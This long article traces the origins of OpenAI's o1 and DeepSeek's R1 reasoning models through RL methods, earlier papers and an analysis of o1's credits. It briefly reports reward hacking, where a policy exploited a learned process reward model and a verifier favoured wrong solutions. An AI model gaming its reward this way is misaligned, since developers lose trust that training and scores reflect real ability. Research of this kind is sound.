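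DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a mathematics benchmark with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at first, but came close to GRPO once the researchers raised λ from 0.95 to 1. This setting determines how much the advantage depends on the value function's estimates at later steps. At λ = 1, with no discounting of later rewards, those estimates cancel out, and the advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted at the current step. PPO therefore did better when it relied less on the value function. This one experiment on a small model shows that training could work without a value function, though one may still be useful.

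Self-play didn't carry over either. R1-Zero's answers compete in that each is scored against the others, but whether 408 is the right answer to 17 × 24 doesn't depend on the other answers. Speaking to Latent Space, Brown divided AlphaGo's history into three stages: learning from human games, adding a large amount of computation during play, and self-play. He said language models had been through the first two but had nothing like the third, and he doubted that they could simply copy it. In two-player games like Go and poker, self-play approaches an equilibrium strategy, which is defensive. Nobody wants that in a field like mathematics, where Brown expected the same procedure to produce strange behaviour.

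### Search and step-by-step rewards

DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaGo's search method to language models. Its researchers prompted a model to mark off the steps in its answers, so that Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) could treat each step as a move. A pre-trained value model guided the search. The researchers planned to train the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, then search again with the improved versions, much as AlphaZero did.

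DeepSeek's researchers ran into two problems when they scaled up this search. First, the number of possible continuations grows far faster for a text than for a chess game, so they capped how many they would explore from each point, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. Second, AlphaGo kept improving because its value estimates did, but DeepSeek could not get a value model that judged partial answers finely enough for that cycle to continue. Search with a fixed value model could still improve answers when the model was in use.

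DeepSeek also abandoned process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the result. It was hard to define a single step in general reasoning, or to judge whether a step was correct without paying people to do it. Because the scorer was a learned model, the policy also found ways to exploit it. Process reward models were good at picking the best of several finished answers, but DeepSeek decided this was not worth the extra computation in large-scale RL.

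DeepSeek cautions that these failures don't show that the approaches cannot work. It gives no scores for either attempt and doesn't say how much effort went into them, so the failures are weak evidence about what another lab might have achieved. They are much better evidence that DeepSeek knew about AlphaZero's method, tried it, and got a strong reasoning model without it.

Statements by OpenAI's researchers about o1 support the same conclusion. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had discussed at length how to get a model to backtrack and try different approaches. They decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and the behaviours emerged without anyone building them in. Interconnects reported that an OpenAI representative at a question-and-answer session for developers described o1 as a model and not a system. This suggests that users were getting one continuous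 chain of thought rather than an answer selected by a hidden search.

Outside observers took some time to accept this. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, first guessed that o1 used rewards for each step in training and a shallow search when answering. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued that plain RL on final answers could explain everything OpenAI had shown. He had seen a related effect in his own work on Tulu 3, an open model that began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" when the team ran RL for longer than was useful. Another outside analysis, *o1 a technical primer*, describes the chain of thought as an implicit search. The term fits a text that tries one approach after another, but this is a much broader sense of "search" than MCTS, which keeps a tree of alternatives and statistics on each.

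OpenAI did use explicit selection in some tests. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when it used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with further training in programming generated many candidate programs for each problem and submitted 50. It scored 213 points with a selection strategy that included a learned scoring function, and would have averaged 156 if it had chosen its submissions at random. These methods closely resemble one that OpenAI had published in 2021 for school mathematics, but they do not resemble MCTS.

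### Language-model research as an alternative source

That method belongs to a line of work that could have led to reasoning models without research on Go or poker. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained GPT-3 models on written solutions, had them produce 100 attempts at each training problem, and labelled each attempt by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict those labels. For a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

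With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model without one, so the extra computation while answering helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in size. Beyond about 400 solutions per problem, results got worse because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly. This early study included a reward for the final answer, a substantial benefit from test-time compute, and a form of reward hacking, but it did not use RL to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

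Chain-of-thought prompting gave models a way to reason in text. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples, with their intermediate steps, before each question. On OpenAI's GSM8K math problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, from 18% to 57% without further training, slightly above the 55% that a GPT-3 model had reached with a verifier. Models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters improved little or not at all.

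People at OpenAI had been trying something similar. Giambattista Parascandolo, a contributor to o1, showed some of his slides from 2021 at an OpenAI forum event soon after the model's release. In one problem, a shop sold 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. Asked directly, GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When prompted to think first, it worked out 203 and 119 and added them to get 322. Parascandolo said the method wasn't robust and the models couldn't reason this way for long. The models also had few examples to imitate, since people rarely write down their inner monologue. He presented RL as the eventual answer to this problem, because it let the model develop its own way of reasoning.

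*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came closer to training of that kind. Its procedure was a loop:

1. A model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question.
2. The researchers keep the chains that end in the right answer.
3. For the questions it got wrong, they tell the model the right answer and ask it to write a chain that leads there.
4. They train the original model on all the successful chains, and repeat.

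A 6-billion-parameter model trained with STaR scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly and 73.0% for a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On the grade-school problems, the score rose from 5.8% to 10.7%. Like reasoning RL, STaR samples solutions, checks their answers and reinforces what worked. The paper notes that this loop approximates a policy-gradient method. The main difference from GRPO is that STaR discards failures, while GRPO also trains the model to make them less likely.

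The last of the four papers, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), led observers to suspect that human judgements of individual steps had gone into o1. The team paid people to mark each step in 75,000 model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, which produced 800,000 labels on 12,000 competition-style problems. A process reward model learned to predict these labels and scored each solution by the probability that every step was right. The team then used it to choose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and its choices were right 78.2% of the time. A model trained only on final answers chose correctly 72.4% of the time, and picking the most common answer was right 69.6% of the time.

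The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller, more controlled comparison, in which the step-by-step labels again did better. Like the 2021 study, however, the experiment tested only the choice among finished solutions, and the team deliberately left out RL. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. Process reward models helped it rank answers and failed only when a policy trained against them for a long time.

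These papers account for the chain of thought, the check on the final answer, the benefit of extra computation and learning from one's own successes, but not for large-scale RL on long chains of thought, which the OpenAI team reported as decisive. Lightman, who led the 2023 study, said he had not expected the o1 method to work so well.

### Training compute and thinking time

Games research also offered the idea that a developer can reach the same performance with either more training or more thinking. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 × 3 up to 9 × 9. He then varied how much tree search each agent did before it moved. Over a wide range, ten times as much training compute cut the test-time compute needed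 for the same performance by a factor of about fifteen. An agent that needed 1,500 steps of search to reach some standard would need about 100 with ten times the training.

The choice matters commercially because a developer pays for training once and for test-time computation on every question. But Jones measured the trade-off between the two for one algorithm on small boards, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a language model, which doesn't search a tree and is far more expensive to train.

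OpenAI's announcement of o1 plotted accuracy on the AIME against the compute used in RL training in one chart and against the compute used in answering in another. In both, accuracy rose fairly smoothly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute by some factor. OpenAI put no figures on the compute axes. Because it varied the two kinds of compute separately, the charts don't show how much answering compute a given amount of training would replace, a tradeoff Jones had measured.

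Lambert also noticed that OpenAI could have produced the second chart in two ways. It might have told the model how long to think, or it might have sampled many answers, sorted them by length and plotted the average accuracy of each group. Only the first method would show that someone could choose the thinking time.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied the training side in more detail in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that as RL compute increases, accuracy on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off towards a ceiling. Many of the details that researchers argue about, such as how to normalise the advantage, mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Other choices changed the ceiling itself, so a recipe that looked better in a small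 run could end up worse in a large one. By fitting a curve to the early part of a run, they accurately predicted the result of continuing to 100,000 GPU-hours.

This study covered only training compute, so it doesn't test the trade-off either. It does qualify the impression that o1's first chart gives, because the middle of an S-curve also looks like a smooth rise on a logarithmic scale, and such a rise doesn't show where the curve will level off.

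### Whether RL creates new ability

AlphaZero began with random moves and became stronger than any human, so its ability came from RL and search. Reasoning models start from a language model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. One view is that RL teaches them new ways to solve problems, and the other is that it makes them more reliable at what they could already sometimes do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With a single attempt, the RL-trained models did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them, which means the base models could solve some problems that the RL-trained models no longer could.

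For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, which gives it a 99% chance of solving each at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises its success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%. The model has become much more useful, but it can solve a narrower range of problems.

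One objection to the measure is that AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right one through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct. By that standard, RL-trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts. But the study used another language model to judge the reasoning, so the result depends on how well that model judged.

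The other objection is that the RL runs were too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. The improvement was greatest where the starting model was weakest, and smaller in areas where it was already good, such as mathematics. But the starting model had learned from R1's answers, so it had already benefited indirectly from R1's RL training.

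DeepSeek's experiments give some support to each side. RL on its first small models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The models became repetitive as their answers got longer, and DeepSeek got large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. This fits Brown's remark to Latent Space that reasoning training on top of GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing, and suggests that a good deal of the ability has to be there before RL begins. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages used to pre-train R1's base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which may have given the model examples to build on.

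To check whether RL needs leaked examples from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek ran it on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. The model then scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version, so RL can work without such examples. This model was no bigger than one of those that had failed, so what a model learns in pre-training probably matters as well as its size.

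The GRPO formula explains part of the disagreement. In any one update, the algorithm can reinforce only answers the model has just produced, so a problem it never solves contributes nothing. Over thousands of updates, though, a model that becomes reliable at one step may start to produce solutions it would almost never have written before. OpenAI's theorem provers improved in this way. Evidence from 2025 suggests that short RL runs on familiar kinds of problem mostly sharpen existing ability, while longer runs on unfamiliar ones can extend it. How far longer runs can extend it in the largest models is unknown, because the labs that train those models rarely release the base models or the details of their runs.

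The analogy with games is weakest when the learner is still unskilled. Even two Go programs that move at random produce a winner to learn from, whereas sixteen bad answers to a hard mathematics problem are usually all wrong. Pre-training, which did not come from games research, addresses this by making the model good enough to succeed occasionally.

### What would show descent

Similar methods don't prove that one came from the other. Policy-gradient RL goes back at least to REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, so OpenAI Five and R1-Zero could have inherited it separately. Several groups also had their own reasons to think that more computation when answering would help.

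Published acknowledgements are better evidence, and DeepSeek's paper contains some. It presents GRPO as a simplification of PPO, which it describes as widely used for training language models, citing InstructGPT. Deep RL therefore reached DeepSeek through preference training, the tradition that the common account contrasts with deep RL. The paper mentions AlphaGo and AlphaZero as the inspiration for the search experiment that failed. The two traditions are harder to separate at OpenAI, because John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, also co-wrote the 2021 verifier study and *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

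The most convincing evidence that o1 borrowed from games would be design documents or code from 2022 and 2023 showing the team taking a specific component from a game-playing project, and a test in which the model did worse without it. OpenAI has published neither. For a looser idea, such as letting the model think for longer, the best available evidence is a record of who proposed it and when. Lightman recalled that Brown repeatedly suggested more thinking time during the project, and that it helped each time. But Parascandolo's slides show an OpenAI researcher pursuing the same idea with GPT-3 in 2021, when Brown was still working on games at Meta.

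## Who is named on OpenAI's o1, and what they worked on before

OpenAI published a credits page for o1 that sorts contributors into tiers. Author lists from the company's earlier projects show what many of them had worked on before. Comparing the two gives a rough test of whether researchers with a background in games led the work.

### The o1 credits

The research part of the page has four main tiers, with 168 names in all:

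| Tier | People |
|---|---|
| Leadership | 7 |
| Foundational contributors | 21 |
| Core contributors | 47 |
| Contributors | 93 |

The leadership tier consists of Jakub Pachocki, Jerry Tworek, Liam Fedus, Łukasz Kaiser, Mark Chen, Szymon Sidor and Wojciech Zaremba. Only Tworek has "overall" beside his name. Two more lists, for executive and supporting leadership, have eight names each. They include Sam Altman, the chief executive, and managers whose part in o1 may have been mainly organisational. Pachocki and Chen are also on the executive list.

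Safety has its own section, with eight "o1 Safety Leads" and further lists for safety research, infrastructure, evaluations and red teaming (trying to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses). This section overlaps with the others, since four of the eight leads, Boaz Barak, Eric Wallace, Saachi Jain and Tejal Patwardhan, are also listed as core contributors or contributors, and Zaremba is on the internal red-teaming list.

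The page gives no criteria for the tiers and doesn't describe what anyone did. Names are alphabetical within each tier, so the list doesn't distinguish a person who had the central idea from one who joined late and fixed something important. Public appearances don't show who contributed most either. Sequoia Capital interviewed Noam Brown, Hunter Lightman and Ilge Akkaya, while OpenAI presented Ahmed El-Kishky, Hongyu Ren and Giambattista Parascandolo at its own forum as three key contributors. All six are in the foundational tier, but Brown, the only one known for game-playing programs, has shaped the popular account of o1 far more than the three OpenAI presented.

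Since the claim is about who led the work, the 28 people in the top two tiers matter most.

### Five earlier papers

Five OpenAI papers from 2019 to 2023 cover the main backgrounds in dispute: games, robotics, preference training and mathematical reasoning with language models. The table shows how many of each paper's authors appear anywhere on the o1 page, including its safety lists, and how many are among the 28.

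| Paper | Year | Authors | On the o1 page | Share | Among the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | 2019 | 25 | 7 | 28% | 3 |
| Robot hand | 2019 | 18 | 6 | 33% | 3 |
| Verifiers for school mathematics | 2021 | 12 | 7 | 58% | 5 |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0 |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step* | 2023 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 4 |

Matching names takes some care. The Leike on the o1 page is Reimar Leike, not Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project. Chris Hesse of the Dota paper appears on the o1 page as Christopher Hesse.

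The seven people credited on both the Dota paper and o1 are all near the top of o1's credits. Pachocki and Sidor are in the leadership tier, and Ilya Sutskever is a foundational contributor. Greg Brockman is on the executive list, and David Farhi, Hesse and Jie Tang are on the supporting list. According to the contribution statement in Berner and colleagues' Dota paper, Pachocki and Sidor set that project's research direction. Two of o1's seven leaders had also led OpenAI's largest games project, which is the best evidence in the credits for the common account.

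Tworek, who led o1 overall, came from the robotics project. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used RL in simulation to train a policy to turn the faces of a cube with a five-fingered robot hand. An algorithm kept widening the range of simulated conditions, such as the size of the cube, so that the policy would work on a real hand. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy learned only how to turn them. The project's members therefore learned how to run large-scale RL, even though the project sounds like an early attempt at machine reasoning.

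Tworek built the simulated cube, worked on the RL training setup and helped improve the algorithm that varied the conditions. Akkaya also worked on the training setup. Zaremba led the whole team, and Bob McGrew, who was later named on o1's executive list, helped set its research directions. The other two people who went on to o1 were Lilian Weng, who worked mainly on the vision system, and Nikolas Tezak, who worked on RL training.

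It is debatable whether robotics belongs to the games tradition. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, reported that the team had used the same RL code as OpenAI Five. But the robot hand had no opponent, no self-play and no search, so it would be wrong to call its researchers "game-playing researchers". Two of the seven o1 leaders co-wrote the Dota paper, and four co-wrote either that paper or the robot-hand paper.

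The mathematics papers share the most names with o1's credits. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe and colleagues, 2021) has three authors in o1's leadership tier (Chen, Kaiser and Tworek) and two among its foundational contributors (Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju). Two more of its authors, Mohammad Bavarian and Hesse, appear lower down or on the supporting list. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study of process supervision by Lightman and colleagues, adds two foundational contributors, Lightman and Sutskever, and one contributor, Bowen Baker. The two mathematics papers account for seven of the 28, compared with six for the Dota and robot-hand papers, and Tworek and Sutskever are in both groups.

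The InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, has by far the lowest overlap with the o1 page. Of its 20 authors, only Sandhini Agarwal and Chong Zhang appear there, both on the safety lists, and Agarwal is one of the eight safety leads. If the 20 represent "the teams that trained chatbots on human preferences", the credits support that half of the common account.

Some names are missing from the o1 credits because people had left OpenAI. By the time the InstructGPT paper came out, Amanda Askell had moved to Anthropic and Paul Christiano to the Alignment Research Center. Leike and John Schulman stayed much longer. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists both under additional leadership, but they had left by the time o1 appeared. A missing name may therefore reflect only a departure, not whether the person's skills were relevant.

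Time alone can't explain the difference, though. The Dota and robot-hand papers came out more than two years before InstructGPT, so their authors had longer to leave OpenAI, yet about three times as large a share of them worked on o1. The 2021 mathematics paper came out only a few months before InstructGPT, and its share is almost six times as high. Either the InstructGPT authors left in unusually large numbers, or those who stayed tended to work on something else, or both.

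### The GPT-4 credits

GPT-4 is a fairer test of the link with preference training, because OpenAI trained many more people in these methods between InstructGPT and o1. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists contributors' roles in detail, and the "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment" section of its credits covers the work that turned the pre-trained model into a usable assistant.

That section has 23 core contributors, and 13 (57%) are on the o1 page. Eight are in the four research tiers, two are executives and three are on safety lists. The people who trained GPT-4 to be an assistant were therefore well represented on o1, even though the InstructGPT paper wasn't.

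Some of them had worked on GPT-4 in roles close to the collection and use of human preferences. Shengjia Zhao, a foundational contributor to o1, was in charge of GPT-4's reward model, and Zaremba led the work on human data. Fedus was "data flywheel lead" and Tworek was in charge of code. Including those in less central roles, 11 of the 28 people in o1's top two tiers worked on this part of GPT-4.

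This is hard to reconcile with the idea that separate groups made the chatbots and the reasoning models. Zhao and Zaremba had certainly helped build a preference-trained model before they worked on o1. The 11 may not all have worked on preferences, because the section also covers programming ability, datasets and software. Akkaya and Jonathan Gordon, for instance, worked on code capability.

The same credits list 14 people under "Foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work". They include Joost Huizinga, Stephanie Lin and Kai Xiao, who did not sign the InstructGPT paper but are on the o1 page's safety lists, as are the two InstructGPT authors who are on the o1 page. This adds a little support to the pattern that those from the early preference-training group who can be matched to o1 worked on its safety, and none is in the research tiers.

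The credits for GPT-4's pre-training raise a different problem for the common account. Of the 18 core contributors, seven had co-written the Dota paper and another four had co-written the robot-hand paper. By this measure, 11 of the 18 (61%) came from games or robotics, a higher share than in o1's leadership tier. Pachocki was the overall lead, Sidor was vice lead for optimization, and Zaremba managed the dataset team.

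A background in games or robotics was just as common among the people who built OpenAI's earlier conventional language model as among those who built its reasoning models. The most likely reason is tenure. Dota 2 and the robot hand were two of the company's biggest projects in 2019, so many employees who had been there long enough to reach senior positions by 2023 or 2024 would have worked on one or the other. That would put Dota researchers at the top of the o1 page even if their experience training game-playing systems had been no use.

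In the account's favour, the people who built OpenAI Five learned to keep a very large training run going for months, and that experience could have been valuable for both GPT-4 and o1. But it is experience with scale and engineering, so it would support a claim about managing large experiments rather than one about bringing game-playing techniques to language models.

### Sorting the 28 by background

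Eleven of the 28 people are named on at least one of the five papers, and placing the other 17 requires other evidence. The table below lists each person under the field of their earliest work recorded in the five papers, the GPT-4 report or the research described in earlier sections. The one exception is Daniel Selsam. He worked on datasets for GPT-4, but he is listed under automated theorem proving because he did research in that field, including work on the Lean proof assistant, before joining OpenAI.

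| Earlier work | Leadership (7) | Foundational contributors (21) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Pachocki, Sidor | Brown, Sutskever | 4 |
| Robotics RL | Tworek, Zaremba | Akkaya | 3 |
| Language models, including mathematics | Chen, Kaiser | Chung, Cobbe, Kondraciuk, Kosaraju, Lightman, Parascandolo, Song, Wei | 10 |
| GPT-4's RL and alignment work | Fedus | Gordon, Yu, Zhao | 4 |
| Theorem proving | None | Selsam | 1 |
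| Not placed | None | Bansal, El-Kishky, Ren, Rohaninejad, Schwarzer, Zhou | 6 |

By this rule, seven of the 28 came from games or robotics and 14 from work on language models. Four of the seven leaders came from games or robotics, compared with only three of the 21 foundational contributors.

Several placements are open to argument:

- **Karl Cobbe** is a primary author of both mathematics papers. But he was also first author of OpenAI's 2018 paper on CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether RL agents can handle levels they haven't seen. He could equally go under games.
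- **Noam Brown** is the clearest case of a games researcher, though his poker programs were not deep RL systems.
- **Jason Wei** belongs with language models. He was first author of the Google paper on chain-of-thought prompting, and his GPT-4 credits are for model safety and evaluations.
- **Łukasz Kaiser** was one of the eight authors of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models. He later worked on RL for Atari games at Google, and then led the work on long context (handling long inputs) for GPT-4. Language models are the better heading, though not the only possible one.
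- **Ilya Sutskever** is under games only because the Dota paper is his earliest work in these records. Cobbe and colleagues cite a 2014 paper of his on networks that turn one sequence into another, which would put him under language models.
- **Francis Song** is under language models for Gopher, DeepMind's large language model of 2021. He had earlier been first author of a DeepMind paper on V-MPO, a deep RL algorithm tested partly on Atari games.
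- **Liam Fedus** is under GPT-4's RL and alignment work because of his role in it, but Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 paper of his among earlier large language models.

Two of the six people the rule doesn't place had also published on deep RL. Max Schwarzer was first author of a 2023 paper on learning Atari games from about two hours of play. Trapit Bansal was first author of a 2017 OpenAI paper in which simulated wrestlers and other figures learned by self-play, and his co-authors included Pachocki, Sidor and Sutskever. So four of the 28 had worked on the same self-play paper seven years before o1, a personal link between games-style research and the reasoning team that a count based only on the Dota paper would not include.

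Moving Cobbe, Song, Schwarzer and Bansal to the RL side raises its total from seven to 11 of the 28, almost equal to the 12 left under language models and GPT-4. This generous count puts deep RL researchers fairly close to half of the top two tiers. A large majority would require also counting people such as Kaiser or Fedus, whose best-known work was on language models.

Classifying people by their earliest work also favours the common account, because OpenAI's staff generally moved from games and robots to language models, and few moved the other way. All seven members of the leadership tier worked on GPT-4 before o1. Classifying them by their most recent work before o1 would move Pachocki, Sidor, Tworek, Zaremba and Akkaya to the language-model group. Even Brown's last project before he joined OpenAI, the Diplomacy program Cicero, was partly a language model.

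One label per person is not enough to describe careers like Tworek's. After the robot hand, he co-wrote the 2021 mathematics paper and then worked on GPT-4. He also worked on Q\*, the project that became Strawberry and then o1, according to Core Memory, a podcast that interviewed him when he left the company. By September 2024, he had spent more of his time at OpenAI on language models than on robots.

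The credits show that people who had run large deep RL projects held most of the positions in o1's leadership tier, and that nobody who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper held one. But games researchers in the strict sense were a minority of both top tiers. Many people on the reasoning team had already been working on language models, and some of them had trained GPT-4 with human preferences.

### Credits for later models

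The same comparison isn't possible for gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists all its contributors alphabetically, without tiers or roles. Pachocki, Chen, Parascandolo, Ren and Schwarzer are all on the list, so at least five of the 28 had some part in the models. But the list also includes Altman, engineers, safety researchers and lawyers, so matching names could show who was still at the company, but not who led the research.

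The counts above cover only o1, and the people in charge may have changed since, so they don't show who led o3, GPT-5 or the models of 2026.

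## First-hand accounts of how OpenAI's reasoning work began

OpenAI's credits list the people who worked on o1, but they give no dates and do not identify whose idea it was. The main sources for those details are participants' recollections in blog posts, podcasts and talks, nearly all from after o1 had succeeded. These accounts begin at different points, ranging from 2020 to 2023. A few records from the time, including a 2017 podcast and slides from 2021, can be used to check parts of them.

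### Altman's post

An undated post by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives the most direct support for the common account. In it, he thanks Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who he thought had received too little public credit. He writes that they scaled up RL for Dota 2 when the conventional wisdom was that RL didn't scale, built much of the infrastructure behind the company's discoveries, and led the pre-training of GPT-4. He adds that they drove the initial ideas behind the reasoning breakthrough together with "Ilya and Lukasz" (Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Łukasz Kaiser).

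So the head of the company credits two leaders of its largest games project with a founding role in reasoning models. But he gives equal credit to Kaiser, a co-inventor of the Transformer, and to Sutskever, who had worked on both language and Dota 2. He also lists GPT-4, a conventional language model, among Pachocki and Sidor's main achievements. The GPT-4 credits largely support this, though "led" slightly overstates Sidor's role.

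No comparable document exists for the claim about reasoning. Altman doesn't say what the initial ideas were or when the four people had them, and he leaves out Jerry Tworek, who led o1 overall. The post is a tribute to two colleagues rather than a full list of who deserves credit.

### From AlphaGo to Dota 2

Pachocki and Sidor gave their own account in *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), an episode of the podcast Before AGI. They had known each other since high school in Gdańsk, when they spent about two months of every year at computer science camps. Neither was a games researcher when he came to OpenAI in about 2017. Pachocki had worked on theoretical computer science at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard. Sidor had gone to MIT to study robotics, inspired by the first *Iron Man* film, and became interested in deep learning because it involved spreading a computation over many machines.

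AlphaGo changed both men's plans. Pachocki had thought that true machine reasoning was a long way off and would need solid mathematical foundations first. He knew that chess programs worked by brute-force search with some rules of thumb, and the failure of the same approach in Go suggested to him that researchers were missing something deep. AlphaGo impressed him because it guided its search with the same kind of neural network that others were using for images; a win over the top players with better rules of thumb might not have. He began to wonder whether deep learning was something to study by experiment, like a physical phenomenon, instead of waiting for a theory. Sidor was just as excited and applied to DeepMind, which turned him down after asking questions about machine-learning theory that he couldn't answer.

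AlphaGo influenced the two men's career decisions, which links games to the later reasoning work, but they did not copy its method. On Pachocki's first day, Sutskever asked whether he would like to work on Dota 2. Much of the effort on RL at OpenAI was going into new algorithms, but Pachocki and Sidor built infrastructure to scale up an existing one. They expected it to hit a barrier that would teach them what was missing. It never did, and they spent two years removing bottlenecks.

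A podcast from the time supports most of this. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (November 2017), Sidor described the Dota project as mostly engineering. He said that scaling algorithms the team had already implemented was usually the fastest way to improve results, and that a good engineer was much more useful to the team than someone who spent months on exotic models. This was nearly a year and a half before OpenAI Five beat the world champions, so he was not speaking with hindsight. Altman, then co-chairman of OpenAI, was a guest on the same episode, so he witnessed this part of the story as well as writing a tribute. The motive that he and Pachocki both give, wanting to see where scaling would break, is harder to check.

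In his essay of September 2026, Pachocki describes the same lesson as one the whole company learned. By around 2017, he writes, several projects had shown that more computing power kept bringing better results. OpenAI sought far more compute than it had planned to use and concentrated its research on a few directions that could use it. He names three kinds of project: self-play, robotics, and a recurrent network (an older design that reads a text one piece at a time) trained to model language. In retrospect, he considers the language network the most notable because it led to GPT. Sutskever may have believed in scaling even earlier. One of Latent Space's hosts pointed out that in emails from OpenAI's founding period, he argued that one big experiment was worth more than a hundred small ones.

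The podcast with Pachocki and Sidor suggests that these people also shared a background in programming and mathematics competitions. Before co-founding OpenAI, Wojciech Zaremba, later one of o1's seven leaders, had tried to draw Pachocki into deep learning, and Pachocki thinks Zaremba had the idea of recruiting people he knew from competitions. The presence of Filip Wolski, one of the inventors of PPO, and Marcin Andrychowicz, who worked on the robot hand, also attracted Pachocki. He had loved programming contests since before high school because their problems did not look solvable until someone wrote a program that solved them. Contest problems also have answers that a computer can check, which reasoning RL needs. A background in competitions may therefore explain the leaders' interest in reasoning just as well as a background in games does, though this is only a guess from a few biographies.

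### Reasoning work before 2023

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gives the earliest date. In *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, he recalled looking at GPT-3's results in 2020, just after OpenAI had trained it, with Sutskever, Alec Radford (the researcher behind the first GPT models) and Dario Amodei, who soon left to found Anthropic. He said the way forward seemed fairly obvious to them: more pre-training, and models that could handle more than text and would eventually operate a computer. They were also beginning to experiment with test-time compute. He said work on reasoning began in earnest in 2021, after the Anthropic founders had left.

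McGrew explained the motive with an example from arithmetic, and his explanation does not depend on games. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers, but only with a scratch pad. GPT-3 had no scratch pad and, for the reason Parascandolo also gave, could not easily learn from the web how to use one.

Records from 2021 are consistent with his date. Giambattista Parascandolo told the OpenAI forum that he joined OpenAI that year specifically to work on reasoning. Another of his old slides shows GPT-3 counting a long list of household objects. It answered 20 and gave the right answer, 14, a probability of only 2%, but it reached 14 when he told it to go through the list step by step. He also plotted accuracy against the number of attempts the model was allowed, and found that an instruction such as "first show your work" raised accuracy a lot. In the same year, Cobbe and colleagues, including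 Kaiser, Tworek and Mark Chen, published their study of verifiers for school mathematics.

Most of the people in these early records were working on language models. Some Dota veterans also appear in them. Chris Hesse co-wrote the verifier study, and the GPT-f paper thanked Pachocki and Sidor for ideas in 2020. But for part of this period, Pachocki and Sidor had a large job on the pre-training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If McGrew remembers correctly, other people at the company were developing the idea of reasoning while Pachocki and Sidor, the two men Altman singles out, were at least some of the time building the next conventional model.

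Sutskever's part is known mainly through Noam Brown, who was still working on games at Meta at the time. Brown told Latent Space that over a meal in late 2021, Sutskever asked him how soon he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work people do. Brown thought it was quite far off, because language models answered instantly and nobody had a general way to make them think first, as programs for poker and Diplomacy did. He said pre-training alone might get there with a quadrillion dollars, but the money would run out first. Sutskever agreed that something was missing but doubted that it would be so hard to find.

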